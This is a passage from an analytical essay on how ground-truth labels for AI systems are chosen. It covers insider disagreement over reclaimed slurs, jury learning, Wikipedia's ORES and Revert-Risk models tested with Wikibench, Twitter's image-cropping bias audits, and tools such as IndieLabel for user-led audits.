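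Agreement was low. Across all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Annotators agreed most about whether the slur was derogatory, but even there alpha was only between 0.19 and 0.33. They answered the question about reporting twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author didn't:

| Should a system report the text? | F-word | N-word | B-word |
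|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is in the group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| If the author is outside it | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Annotators may have agreed on most of the n-word texts even though alpha was negative. If each annotator reported 95 of the 100 texts but chose the five exceptions independently, any two would agree on about 90 texts. Chance alone would produce that much agreement, so alpha would be close to zero. Something similar may have happened here, since both annotators whom the researchers interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people could acceptably use it.

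Some of the disagreement came from missing facts. Two annotators read a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one connected it with Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*. With more context, they might have agreed. Other differences were about norms or personal history. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word and regarded it as belonging to gay men who aren't trans, which would make other LGBTQ+ people outsiders to the word.

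The study is too small to show how divided these communities are as a whole. Chance and colleagues recruited through three networks for people in artificial intelligence and machine learning (Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML), and they don't claim that the results generalise. They also didn't ask any outsiders to label the texts, so the study can't show whether outsiders would have agreed with one another more or less than insiders did.

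It is still enough to challenge treating group membership as a gold standard. A gold standard should give roughly the same label whichever qualified person applies it. If six members of a group disagree about a text, the "correct" label may depend on which of them an engineer hires. A majority vote would only hide the disagreement, and it wouldn't settle who may speak for the group.

In-group labels remain valuable even when insiders disagree with each other, because their disagreement doesn't show that outsiders are right. Insiders as a group can still differ systematically from outsiders, as they did in ModelCitizens, and they often have relevant knowledge. Annotators labeling texts that contained the f-word noticed that some used it as British slang for a cigarette. Perspective gave one of these texts, about smoking 20 at once, a much higher hate score than the annotators' answers would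 justify.

Insiders also changed their answers according to who was speaking, which Perspective can't do because its only input is the text. Chance and colleagues compared its score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each text. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author wasn't Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was. In effect, Perspective scores everyone who uses the word as an outsider. A system given the author's race could do better, but the researchers oppose predicting people's identities for this purpose because it would support surveillance.

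### Choosing a jury

If a group has no single view, a classifier could keep its members' views separate and let someone decide how to combine them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. It uses the comment's text, the annotator's demographic groups and the annotator's own past ratings, much as a film site predicts what a customer will like.
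2. The person running the system chooses the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men. Seats can also go to narrower groups, such as Black LGBTQ+ women, or to particular annotators.
3. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result as the verdict.

The classifier was trained on the ratings from the 2021 survey, which run from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). A rating of 1 or more counts as toxic.

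Information about individual annotators improved the new model's predictions more than information about their groups did. An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. The error was 0.81 for a version of the new model given only annotators' groups and 0.61 for the full version, which also used information about each annotator. The improvement over the ordinary classifier was especially large for Black annotators, for whom the full model reduced the average error from 1.12 points to 0.65.

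A small example shows how much can depend on the choice of jurors. Suppose a comment contains a reclaimed slur. The model predicts that members of the community would rate it 0.5 on average and that every outsider would rate it 1.4. The verdict of a 12-person jury then depends on how many seats each side has:

| Community seats | Outsider seats | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.40 | Toxic |
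| 2 | 10 | 1.25 | Toxic |
| 5 | 7 | 1.03 | Toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 0.95 | Not toxic |
| 12 | 0 | 0.50 | Not toxic |

If the community makes up a sixth of the website's users, it gets two seats on a jury that mirrors the users, and that jury finds the comment toxic. If the seats are divided equally, the jury finds it not toxic. Both juries use the same predictions, and more accurate predictions wouldn't settle which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues also wrote software that finds the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict. Here, the verdict reverses when the community goes from five seats to six.

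The choice of individuals matters too. Suppose the community's average of 0.5 comes from half its members rating the comment 0 and the other half rating it 1. A jury with six community seats would find the comment toxic if it happened to draw four or more of the stricter members, which would occur in about 34% of juries with that composition. The median verdict is still "not toxic", but the system also reports how the juries split, so a moderator can see that the case was close.

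To see how people would use the system, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to choose 12-person juries for an imaginary social network. They could analyse the juries chosen by 16 of the moderators, which had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found among the dataset's annotators. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. The changes tended to be on divisive comments, with pairs of annotators disagreeing 46.4% of the time about comments whose label changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

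The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. The new model predicted ratings more accurately than the ordinary classifier even with the usual mix of annotators, so switching models alone would have changed some decisions. A fairer test would compare the new model's decisions under the moderators' juries with its decisions under a jury that mirrored the dataset. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the changes a real community would consider improvements.

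In this study, moderators set the standard for judging comments by choosing the jury. Members of the affected groups contributed past ratings but had no say in the jury's composition, and no juror read the new comments or discussed them with anyone. IndieLabel, a tool for user-led audits, applies a similar method to one person's labels, so an ordinary user can set the standard. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a company could exclude a relevant group or blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected argue about it, though a company could still ignore the objections.

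## Wikipedia: two test sets that rank the same models in opposite order

Wikipedia's volunteer editors usually settle disagreements by discussion, unlike the jurors in jury learning. In 2023 twelve of them labelled edits through discussion to test the site's damage-detection models. The older of two models did better on these labels, although its replacement had done better in its developers' own tests.

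Most edits to Wikipedia appear before anyone has checked them. Volunteers called patrollers look through recent edits and revert the bad ones, restoring the earlier version. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) estimates that checking all 290,000 daily edits across Wikipedia's language editions would take 483 hours a day, even at ten edits a minute. A model that scores each edit lets patrollers skip about 90% of them and still see nearly all the blatant vandalism.

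Patrollers' software highlights edits that score above some threshold. At one threshold on English Wikipedia, the model flagged 12% of edits and caught 75% of the damaging ones. Only about one in five flagged edits was damaging, so a person still had to judge each one.

### Labels and reverts

ORES is a service that hosts models for many Wikipedia language editions. Volunteers from each edition label a sample of edits used to build the damage models. They mark whether each edit is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith, because patrollers want to treat a beginner's mistake differently from vandalism. The labelling page hides who made the edit to reduce prejudice against certain kinds of editor.

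The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, later built a replacement called Revert-Risk. It predicts whether somebody will revert an edit, and its training labels come from Wikipedia's records of past reverts. The Foundation's *ORES* documentation calls these reverts "implicit annotations". They exist in every language and cost nothing to collect, so the Foundation can retrain the model whenever it likes.

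One version of Revert-Risk works in any language because it doesn't depend on particular words. According to Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, its inputs include changes in an article's references, images and links, as well as the editor's account age and edit count. The same page warns that the model may be biased against new and unregistered editors.

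Using reverts as labels has the same weakness as using Reddit moderators' removals. Reverts record what people did, which may differ from what the community thinks they should have done. Some early ORES models also learned from reverts, and Wikimedia's 2022 documentation listed the variety of reasons for reverting as a drawback of that method.

### Errors that local editors found

ORES's developers relied on editors to tell them when a model made mistakes. On Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could report false positives. Within hours, patrollers had sorted the errors by theme. One theme was corrections to the verb "avere" ("to have"). The developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words because vandals in many languages type laughter into articles, but in Italian "ha" means "has". They took it off the Italian list and the model improved. Halfaker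 and Geiger say they might never have found the problem without these reports.

People could spot that error without statistics, and once someone explained the Italian word, nobody had reason to dispute it. Other complaints took more technical work to check. Soon after ORES launched, people reported that it was biased against unregistered editors. To investigate, the developers rescored edits as if an unregistered person had made all of them. One type of model then flagged nearly everything as damaging, while another could still tell good edits from bad. The developers learned from this test which type of model to use.

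On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote PatruBOT, a bot that automatically reverted every edit with an ORES score above a certain threshold, and set that threshold far too low. Without help from the Foundation, editors collected the bot's mistakes on a wiki page and agreed that there were too many, and a volunteer administrator blocked it. A successor with a higher threshold took over in 2018.

Editors' judgments can also conflict with a model's test scores. Basque editors complained that a model rating article quality gave too much weight to category links. The developers removed that input. The model's test scores fell slightly, but editors said its ratings better matched their idea of quality, and the developers kept the change.

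*ORES-Inspect* describes a tool meant to help English Wikipedia editors turn hunches about such errors into stronger evidence. People who collect false positives learn how a model fails, but to find out how often it fails, or whether another model would do better, they need a set of edits with labels they trust.

### How Wikibench collects labels

ORES's labelling tool gave each edit to one volunteer, who worked alone. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, built a tool that lets editors label together on Wikipedia itself. It works like this:

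1. While patrolling, an editor chooses an edit and labels it as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. The editor can mark a label as low-confidence and add a note.
2. The first person's answer becomes the edit's "primary label", which is meant to represent the community's view. If a later editor's label differs, the software suggests a discussion.
3. Editors discuss the edit on its own talk page and can change their individual labels. Anyone can also change the primary label, and the software notifies the earlier labellers. The majority doesn't automatically win, because Wikipedia's norms favour discussion over polling.
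4. A public page lists every edit in the dataset. Editors can sort it to find the edits with the most disagreement or the fewest labels.
5. The finished dataset keeps everyone's individual labels and confidence alongside the primary label.

Twelve editors of English Wikipedia tried this for a week in 2023 and produced a dataset of 757 edits. Kuo and colleagues asked each editor for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days. They offered $150, which some editors declined.

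Some disagreements ended when one editor supplied a fact. An editor saw nothing wrong with adding a photograph of a Southeast Asian coffee to an article until a participant from Singapore pointed out that it showed a company logo, which made it a copyright violation. Other disagreements persisted, such as one over an edit that split up a link. Some editors cited Wikipedia's style guidelines, while others said the edit made the text easier to read. The individual labels record this disagreement.

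To check the primary labels, Kuo and colleagues had the participants relabel 90 edits from ORES's labelling tool, and the new labels differed from the old ones on 33. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. This suggests that different groups of editors tend to reach the same labels through discussion, at least on difficult cases (the researchers had chosen many edits likely to cause disagreement).

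But editors never discussed many of the 757 edits. Only 57% received labels from two or more people, so for the rest, the "community's view" is one editor's opinion that nobody had yet challenged.

### The rankings reverse

Kuo and colleagues used the primary labels to compare ORES with the language-agnostic version of Revert-Risk. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen damaging edit above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

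ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The sample is large enough that the gap probably isn't due to chance alone. But according to the Foundation's documentation, Revert-Risk beats ORES in almost all scenarios if one treats ORES's damage score as a prediction of reverts. The best published figures are for a multilingual version of Revert-Risk, which also uses the text. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, tested it on edits from a week in July 2022.

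| What counts as the correct answer | ORES | Revert-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Editors' primary labels, English Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.79 (language-agnostic version) |
| Whether somebody reverted the edit, many languages | 0.84 | 0.88 (multilingual version) |

One edit in the Wikibench dataset shows how the rankings can reverse. An editor repaired an article that a vandal had damaged. The vandal reverted the repair, and the two kept undoing each other's changes in an edit war. Revert-Risk had predicted that somebody would revert the repair, while ORES rated the repair harmless. Judged by revert history, Revert-Risk was right and ORES was wrong. But the participants also considered the repair harmless, so by their labels ORES was right and Revert-Risk had produced a false positive, which might have led a patroller who trusted it to help the vandal.

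Edit wars can't be the whole explanation, because Trokhymovych and colleagues removed reverts that the next edit undid. But people also revert edits over style or content, and damage that nobody notices stays recorded as a good edit.

Reverts also depend heavily on who made the edit. In the developers' test, a rule that flagged all edits by unregistered people, and only those, scored an AUC of 0.75. Patrollers had reverted unregistered people's edits 7.9 times as often as registered people's. ORES flagged them 20 times as often and the best multilingual model 9.5 times as often, so Trokhymovych and colleagues reasonably call their model less biased. But if patrollers are too quick to revert unregistered people, the 7.9 ratio is too high, and a model that matched it would reproduce their bias. Testing against past reverts can't detect this, because it treats the patrollers' decisions as correct.

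### How much the comparison proves

Besides their labels, the two tests differ in the versions of Revert-Risk, the languages and the kinds of edits they used. Wikibench participants chose edits while patrolling and labelled 61% of them damaging, whereas patrollers had reverted only 7% of the edits in the developers' test set. A cleaner experiment would score the same models on the same edits against both sets of labels, which neither study did.

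The 90 edits from ORES's labelling tool may also have favoured ORES. Kuo and colleagues chose 30 of them because a volunteer's label conflicted with what had happened to the edit, as when nobody reverted an edit that the volunteer had called damaging. A model trained on volunteers' labels has an advantage on such cases. But AUC is calculated from pairs of edits, and at most about a tenth of the pairs include one of those 30. For those pairs to account for the whole gap, ORES would have had to rank them correctly about 50 percentage points more often than Revert-Risk did. The 30 edits could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

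Both sides also had a stake in the result. Aaron Halfaker, who led ORES's development, co-wrote the Wikibench paper, and several of Revert-Risk's developers worked for the Foundation that wanted to adopt it. The ranking depended on the choice of measure too. At the default threshold of 0.5, the best multilingual model scored 4.5% below ORES on Macro-F1, even with reverts as the labels. Trokhymovych and colleagues had a good reason to prefer AUC, since each wiki chooses its own threshold.

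The exact size of ORES's lead is therefore uncertain, but the objection to relying on revert history doesn't depend on it. When the labels come from revert history, a model can improve its score by copying patrollers' mistakes, just as it can by copying Perspective's mistakes in tests graded by Perspective.

### Rewriting "damaging"

The researchers began with a circular definition, that an edit was damaging if it caused damage to the article. Early in the week, participants disagreed about an edit that added more links to a passage already full of them. One said that too many links make an article hard to read. Another agreed that there were too many, but didn't think that amounted to damage. Five people joined the discussion, which moved from that edit to what "damaging" should mean in general.

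They wrote a new definition, under which an edit is damaging if it leaves the article worse than it was before, regardless of what else the editor could have improved. An edit that makes no difference either way is "not damaging" by default. Neatly formatted false information counts as damaging. They also wrote that labellers should assume good faith unless they have a concrete reason for suspicion.

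This widened the difference between the community's labels and revert history. When someone reverts a pointless but harmless change, it is labeled as reverted in Revert-Risk's training data. But the change is not damaging under the new definition, so a model that flags it has made an error.

Participants also decided what belonged in the dataset. Wikipedia's administrators had hidden some of the labelled edits from public view. A few participants were administrators and could still see these edits. One person suggested labelling them damaging, but the group removed them so that everyone could inspect the whole dataset.

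Finally, the editors warned in their statement that the edits aren't a representative sample, and called for a strong consensus before anyone uses the data on Wikipedia for anything outside the research project. Choosing which model to run on the site would presumably be such a use, so under the editors' terms, the result that favoured ORES wasn't enough to settle that choice without wider agreement.

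### Twelve patrollers

Twelve volunteers can't represent English Wikipedia's editors, about 66,000 of whom were active each month in 2019. Kuo and colleagues recruited the twelve by advertising on Wikipedia, Reddit and Discord, including a Discord server for people who fight vandalism, and by writing to active patrollers. Ten of the participants patrolled daily, and even the least active had made about 900 edits.

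These people were well qualified to apply Wikipedia's rules, but few of them were likely to have their own good edits wrongly flagged. A newcomer whose first edit is reverted may see "damaging" differently. Halfaker and Geiger describe how efficient, impersonal quality control drove newcomers away and reduced the number of editors. No newcomers took part, and neither did readers, who see the vandalism that patrollers miss. The five editors who checked the labels had also volunteered for the study, so their agreement is weak evidence of what these groups would want.

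Discussion can also favour people with status. One participant worried that because everyone could see who had chosen which label, the "small guys" would follow the "big guys". If a group defers to its most experienced member, it will record a consensus that the others may not share. Having people label individually only partly prevents this, since they can see earlier labels before choosing their own.

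### Which model Wikipedia uses now

Wikipedia uses both. ORES's damage and good-faith models now run on newer servers. The Foundation has stopped retraining them or extending them to new languages, but it promises in its documentation not to remove them without consulting the community. In a September 2023 mailing-list exchange, Halfaker objected to the planned replacement, arguing that reverts are a poor signal of damage and that patrollers need to distinguish vandalism from honest mistakes. Luca Toscano, an engineer on the Foundation's machine-learning team, replied that most of the old models had learned from data that was years old, and that people who had switched to Revert-Risk were happy with it.

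Chris, a colleague of Toscano's, added an argument about fairness. After years of work, models built separately for each wiki covered only about 33 of 330 wikis. Better labels in English don't help patrollers whose language has no labels, and for them the realistic alternative to Revert-Risk may be no model. This is a strong reason to offer Revert-Risk to those wikis, but a weaker reason to replace ORES where ORES already works.

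The Foundation has largely followed that division. In late 2025, it rolled out Revert-Risk to wikis without ORES's damage models, including the German and Japanese editions, according to *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public work tracker. Another task there, *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, proposes offering the model alongside the ORES filters and was still open in March 2026. The language-agnostic model had reached version 3 by January 2026, so the 0.79 from 2023 may not describe its current performance.

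For the late-2025 rollout, engineers set each wiki's threshold so that the model would flag 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. They left out edits that were themselves reverts, including repairs like the one in the edit war. At those thresholds, the model caught 92% of the edits that people had reverted on Norwegian Wikipedia, but only 30% on Malay Wikipedia. Revert history is useful for finding such differences, but it can't show whether Malay patrollers would agree that the edits the model caught were damaging, and the analysis included no labels from them.

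Wikimedia Design also describes an automated moderation system that uses Revert-Risk to revert edits likely to be damaging without a patroller, with settings that each community can choose. These reverts enter Wikipedia's records too. Unless the developers exclude them when they train later versions, some of the model's false positives will become training examples of edits that deserved reverting.

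## Twitter's photo cropping and later audits led by users

Italian Wikipedia's patrollers could report a model's mistakes on a page that the developers read. On Twitter (now X), users who suspected a fault in the program that cropped their photos investigated it publicly, with almost no help from the company.

### The crop and its first test

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine-learning model to choose which part of a large photo to show in the preview. The model had learned from records of where people look in pictures. As Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra explain in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the model gave each point on a grid a score for how likely people were to look there. The software then cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point, or around the centre if the scores were nearly symmetrical from left to right.

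The crop depended only on the highest-scoring point. If two faces couldn't both fit in the preview, it showed the one with the higher score. Everyone who posted the same photo got the same preview, so a tiny difference in scores could decide who appeared in a widely shared picture.

Twitter tested the model for bias before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), testers put two faces from different groups into one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female) and found no bias. Twitter didn't publish the test at the time and later called that an oversight.

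### Flipped photos and swapped ties

An early complaint concerned a picture of two women and two men that the technology site VentureBeat shared in January 2019. Twitter's preview kept the men's heads but cut off the women's and showed their chests instead. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, found that few people joined the discussion, and that some of it was about whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame.

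In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland posted screenshots of a Zoom call on Twitter to show that the video software wasn't recognising a Black colleague's face. Both were in the picture, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the left and right sides of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him.

Thousands of people joined the discussion. One user put photos of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the colors of their ties might explain the result, since McConnell's was red and Obama's was blue. A user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

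Shen and colleagues call this "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people detect, investigate or try to understand a system's harmful behaviour through their ordinary use of it.

Swapping the ties and changing nothing else was a proper experiment, but it ruled out the tie as the cause for only one pair of photos and couldn't show how often the model would choose a white face over a Black one. People also probably shared striking results more than dull ones. One user pointed out that single examples couldn't establish a systematic bias, and another ran 92 trials with faces from a research collection.

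That larger test favoured Black faces, the opposite of what the viral examples suggested. Yee and colleagues think the plain white backgrounds may explain this, because darker skin stands out against them. With only 92 trials, the result could also have been chance.

### Ten thousand pairs

Twitter promised further analysis in October 2020. Yee and colleagues, who worked for the company, took their research questions from the users' complaints. They collected photos of celebrities whose race and gender were on public record, then drew 10,000 random pairs for each comparison and noted which photo contained the point the model scored highest. Without bias, each group's photo would contain that point in 50% of pairs.

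Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as gaps from an even split. The table converts them into percentages and adds the largest gap in the full study, which is between white women and Black men.

| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
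| White and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

Users had been right about race. On gender, Twitter says people had posted examples of the model choosing men over women, but overall it chose women more often. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues credit users with finding the preference for women, though that result seems to have come from Twitter's own measurements.

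Twitter's first test may have missed these gaps because it ran too few trials. Shen and colleagues say that people were using the crop in ways Twitter hadn't anticipated, but that seems less likely because the company had anticipated exactly this comparison, a white face beside a Black one. If a model chooses the white face in 54% of pairs, a test of 200 pairs has less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant gap. For the 58% preference for women, the chance is about three in five. Assuming the first test used similar photos, it would have missed both gaps about a third of the time. Twitter would have needed about 1,200 pairs to have a four-in-five chance of catching the racial gap.

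Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point for the later figures, but this covers only variation from the random pairing of photos. One of the four groups had just 213 photos, and a different set of celebrities might have produced somewhat different gaps.

The result also depended on putting two photos side by side. When the researchers scored each photo separately, the model chose Black men over white men, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more once the two were joined. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it wouldn't excuse the disparity even if correct.

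The researchers also examined the complaint that the model focused on women's bodies. Among 100 photos of men and 100 of women, the crop missed the head in no more than three of each, usually because it had landed on something like a sports shirt number. Twitter concluded that it had no evidence of such a bias. The results are reasonable evidence against a general tendency, but each photo showed a single celebrity, whereas VentureBeat's picture showed four people. The researchers therefore didn't test the situation that had prompted the complaint.

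### Giving users the choice

Yee and colleagues argue that adjusting Twitter's model to choose each group half the time wouldn't have been enough, because people would still have had no say in how a picture represented them. A model that chose Black and white faces equally often could still cut out the person a user most wanted to show. Users had also complained about this lack of control, which no measure of parity can detect.

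In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version of its phone apps that showed photos of standard shapes in full, and it soon released this version to everyone. Users could also see how a photo would look before they posted it. Twitter concluded that how to crop a picture is a decision "best made by people".

Users therefore raised the suspicion, ran the first experiments and publicized the problem. They also supplied the principle behind the remedy, that people should control their own pictures, though only Twitter could change the preview. The statistics Twitter later published showed how large the gaps were and corrected a mistaken impression about gender. They seem to have mattered less to the remedy, since Twitter had promised users more control in October 2020, seven months before publishing them.

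Later in 2021, Twitter offered rewards to outsiders who found further harms in the cropping model. Lam, Pan and colleagues report that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

### Publicity and proof

A crowd can also be wrong, or unable to prove that it is right. Shen and colleagues compare two cases involving review websites. On Booking.com, unhappy hotel guests gave the lowest mark on every question and expected a score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave the hotel 2.5. The guests couldn't talk to one another on the site and attracted little publicity, but anyone could confirm the problem by filling in the form. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

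Small business owners on Yelp suspected that the company hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, gained wide publicity and sued, but lost for lack of evidence. Their claim was much harder to establish than the hotel guests', because testing it would require comparing many businesses that advertised with similar ones that didn't, and ruling out Yelp's other reasons for hiding a review.

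Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases of everyday auditing, partly by searching news and social media for words such as "bias" and "harm". This is a good way to learn how such audits unfold, but it can't show how often users' suspicions are correct, because unfounded suspicions rarely make the news.

### How IndieLabel works

Users who want to go beyond single examples need many more labels than one person can comfortably produce. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built IndieLabel to deal with this. It lets someone without technical training audit Perspective API. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

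1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool picks comments from across the range, with extra ones close to the line between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool learns to predict how this user would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The user chooses a topic, or creates one by typing in some words. A chart then shows where Perspective's scores for comments on that topic agree with the user's predicted ratings and where they differ.
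4. The user reads the comments behind the differences, selects examples and writes down why Perspective got them wrong. These go into a report for the developers.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The second step predicts ratings much as jury learning does, through collaborative filtering, which uses the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose a new user and an earlier annotator agree on 18 of the 20 comments, including two in which both consider a reclaimed slur harmless. If the earlier annotator also found a third comment with that slur harmless, the tool will tend to predict that the new user would too. In practice, the tool uses many annotators' ratings at once.

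IndieLabel treats the user's opinion as the reference label, but for most comments it has only a prediction of that opinion. A difference on the chart may therefore come from a wrong prediction rather than an error by Perspective. Users catch these wrong predictions when they read the comments before reporting them. This check misses comments where the tool wrongly predicts that the user would agree with Perspective, because the user has no reason to look at them.

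Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 17 non-technical people. Working separately, participants found problems that experts had already reported. They also raised others, such as Perspective missing veiled hate and flagging reclaimed slurs too readily. Some said it flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race or sexual assault.

Stanford HAI says some of these problems "hadn't been flagged before". Lam and colleagues more cautiously call them "previously underreported", which leaves open the possibility that experts had already noticed them. The participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether.

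Lam and colleagues later released a public version that sends reports to an independent database of AI flaws. That makes the reports easier to find, but the people who run the database can't change Perspective.

### Later studies of non-experts

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 people look for harmful results in Google Images, then asked them to keep a diary for two weeks. The participants submitted 160 reports of possible harm, on topics such as race, disability, religion and body type. They decided where to look largely from their own experience of bias. This helps explain how users find things that experts don't think to test, but it also means they may overlook harms outside their experience. None of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative, for example.

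Companies that want to use such reports have to choose the right people and decide how to combine what they say. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, who said that both were difficult. They warned that a majority vote could hide the bias an audit was meant to find. Suppose a company asks 100 users to test a voice assistant, and four of them have an accent that it can't understand. If those four report the problem and the other 96 report nothing, a company that goes by majority vote will conclude that the assistant works well.

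*WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that guides users through an audit of an image generator and is meant to produce findings that developers can act on. The paper cites earlier studies in which users found harmful biases that expert auditors had missed in image generators.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 non-experts to judge descriptions of 13 government systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Each person saw up to three descriptions, rated how risky a mistake would be, and picked from a list the groups that the system might harm.

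On average, they picked 51.6% of the groups that the researchers expected, and in 81.5% of responses they picked at least one. They were good at spotting risks to racial and ethnic groups, but picked gender only half the times it was expected and parental status 29% of the time. Some also picked groups, such as veterans, that the researchers hadn't expected in any scenario. The study calls these choices "false positives".

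These figures are weaker evidence about experts and non-experts than they seem. The researchers wrote the answer key, so a "false positive" might be a real harm they had overlooked. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and most probably had no personal stake in the systems. They also saw only short descriptions, not a working system's decisions, so the study tested whether they could anticipate harm rather than detect errors.

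Participants' risk ratings rose with the severity the researchers had assigned, but only by 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale. The ratings didn't vary significantly with gender, age, income, education or minority status. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that public consultations should concentrate on good discussion rather than demographic representation.

That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The sample included only 14 disabled people and five immigrants or refugees, so the study could easily have missed real differences. (Its demographics section lists 130 participants, not 110.) The 2021 survey of toxicity ratings, with more than 17,000 people, did find differences between groups, though on a different task.

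The value of local knowledge is clearer in Hawai'i. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 public school educators, who work under a state mandate to teach Hawaiian language and culture. The researchers identified five concerns about what chatbots and image generators produce:

- false statements about Hawaiian culture or history
- superficial references to it
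- history told from a Western point of view
- a lack of diversity
- treating Hawaiian culture as something from the past

One teacher noticed that ChatGPT confused two traditional stories about Māui, one about finding the Hawaiian islands and one about capturing the sun. Anyone with the right books could confirm this factual error. Other problems were harder for outsiders to see. Asked for a maths puzzle for children in Honolulu, a chatbot wrote one about picking pineapples. The teachers associated pineapples with colonisation and would have preferred taro, but an outsider might take the pineapples for harmless local colour.

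In ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, Hawaiians welcomed him at first, tensions grew, and he died in Hawaii in 1779. The account left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, though a fact-checker might pass every sentence in it.

The workshops had no comparison group of outside auditors. The researchers also chose the pineapple puzzle and the Cook conversation beforehand, with advice from educators in Hawai'i, so the participants didn't discover those examples themselves. The Māui story is better evidence because the teacher had come across it at work. Half the participants said they had encountered bias when using AI for teaching.

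### Chatbots that answer each user differently

Twitter's crop was easy to test from outside because anyone who posted the same picture got the same preview. A chatbot is harder to test because its reply can depend on earlier messages, what the service has stored about the user and the personality the user has given the chatbot. An auditor who opens a new account and types a user's question may get a different answer from the one the user got. The auditor could invent a user, but would struggle to reproduce months of someone's conversations. The real conversations are usually private, so the auditor can't read them.

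The problem is especially clear with AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) looks at how users respond when a companion makes a biased or discriminatory statement. It argues that some harms arise, or are seen as harms, only in circumstances that outside auditors don't anticipate. A remark about someone's weight might look harmless to a stranger but not to a user who has told the companion about an eating disorder.

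The study also found that users try to correct their companions. If they succeed, an auditor who later examines the account may find nothing wrong, while other people's companions behave as before.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that collects real chatbot conversations shared by members of a community, along with what each person wanted and whether they thought they got it. Researchers can then look for patterns that no single user could see, much as gig workers have done by pooling their pay records. But people choose whether to take part, so the conversations won't be a random sample. And a user who believes a false answer will probably record the conversation as a success.

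### Do users find what experts miss?

Shen and colleagues cite a company team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter, by contrast, had looked specifically for racial bias and missed it.

These are real failures, but users had advantages besides their knowledge and experience. They far outnumbered the experts, and they were using the finished product. Suppose an expert has a 10% chance of noticing a certain fault and an ordinary user has a 1% chance. If everyone works independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five experts notices it, while at least one of a thousand users is almost certain to.

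IndieLabel's participants had no such advantage in numbers, and much of what they found repeated earlier expert audits. Their results are good evidence that non-experts can do useful auditing work with the right tool, but finding a known problem again doesn't show that experts had missed anything. The additional problems they raised are more relevant to that question, but nobody gave experts the same tool and half hour, so the study can't show whether experts would have raised them too.

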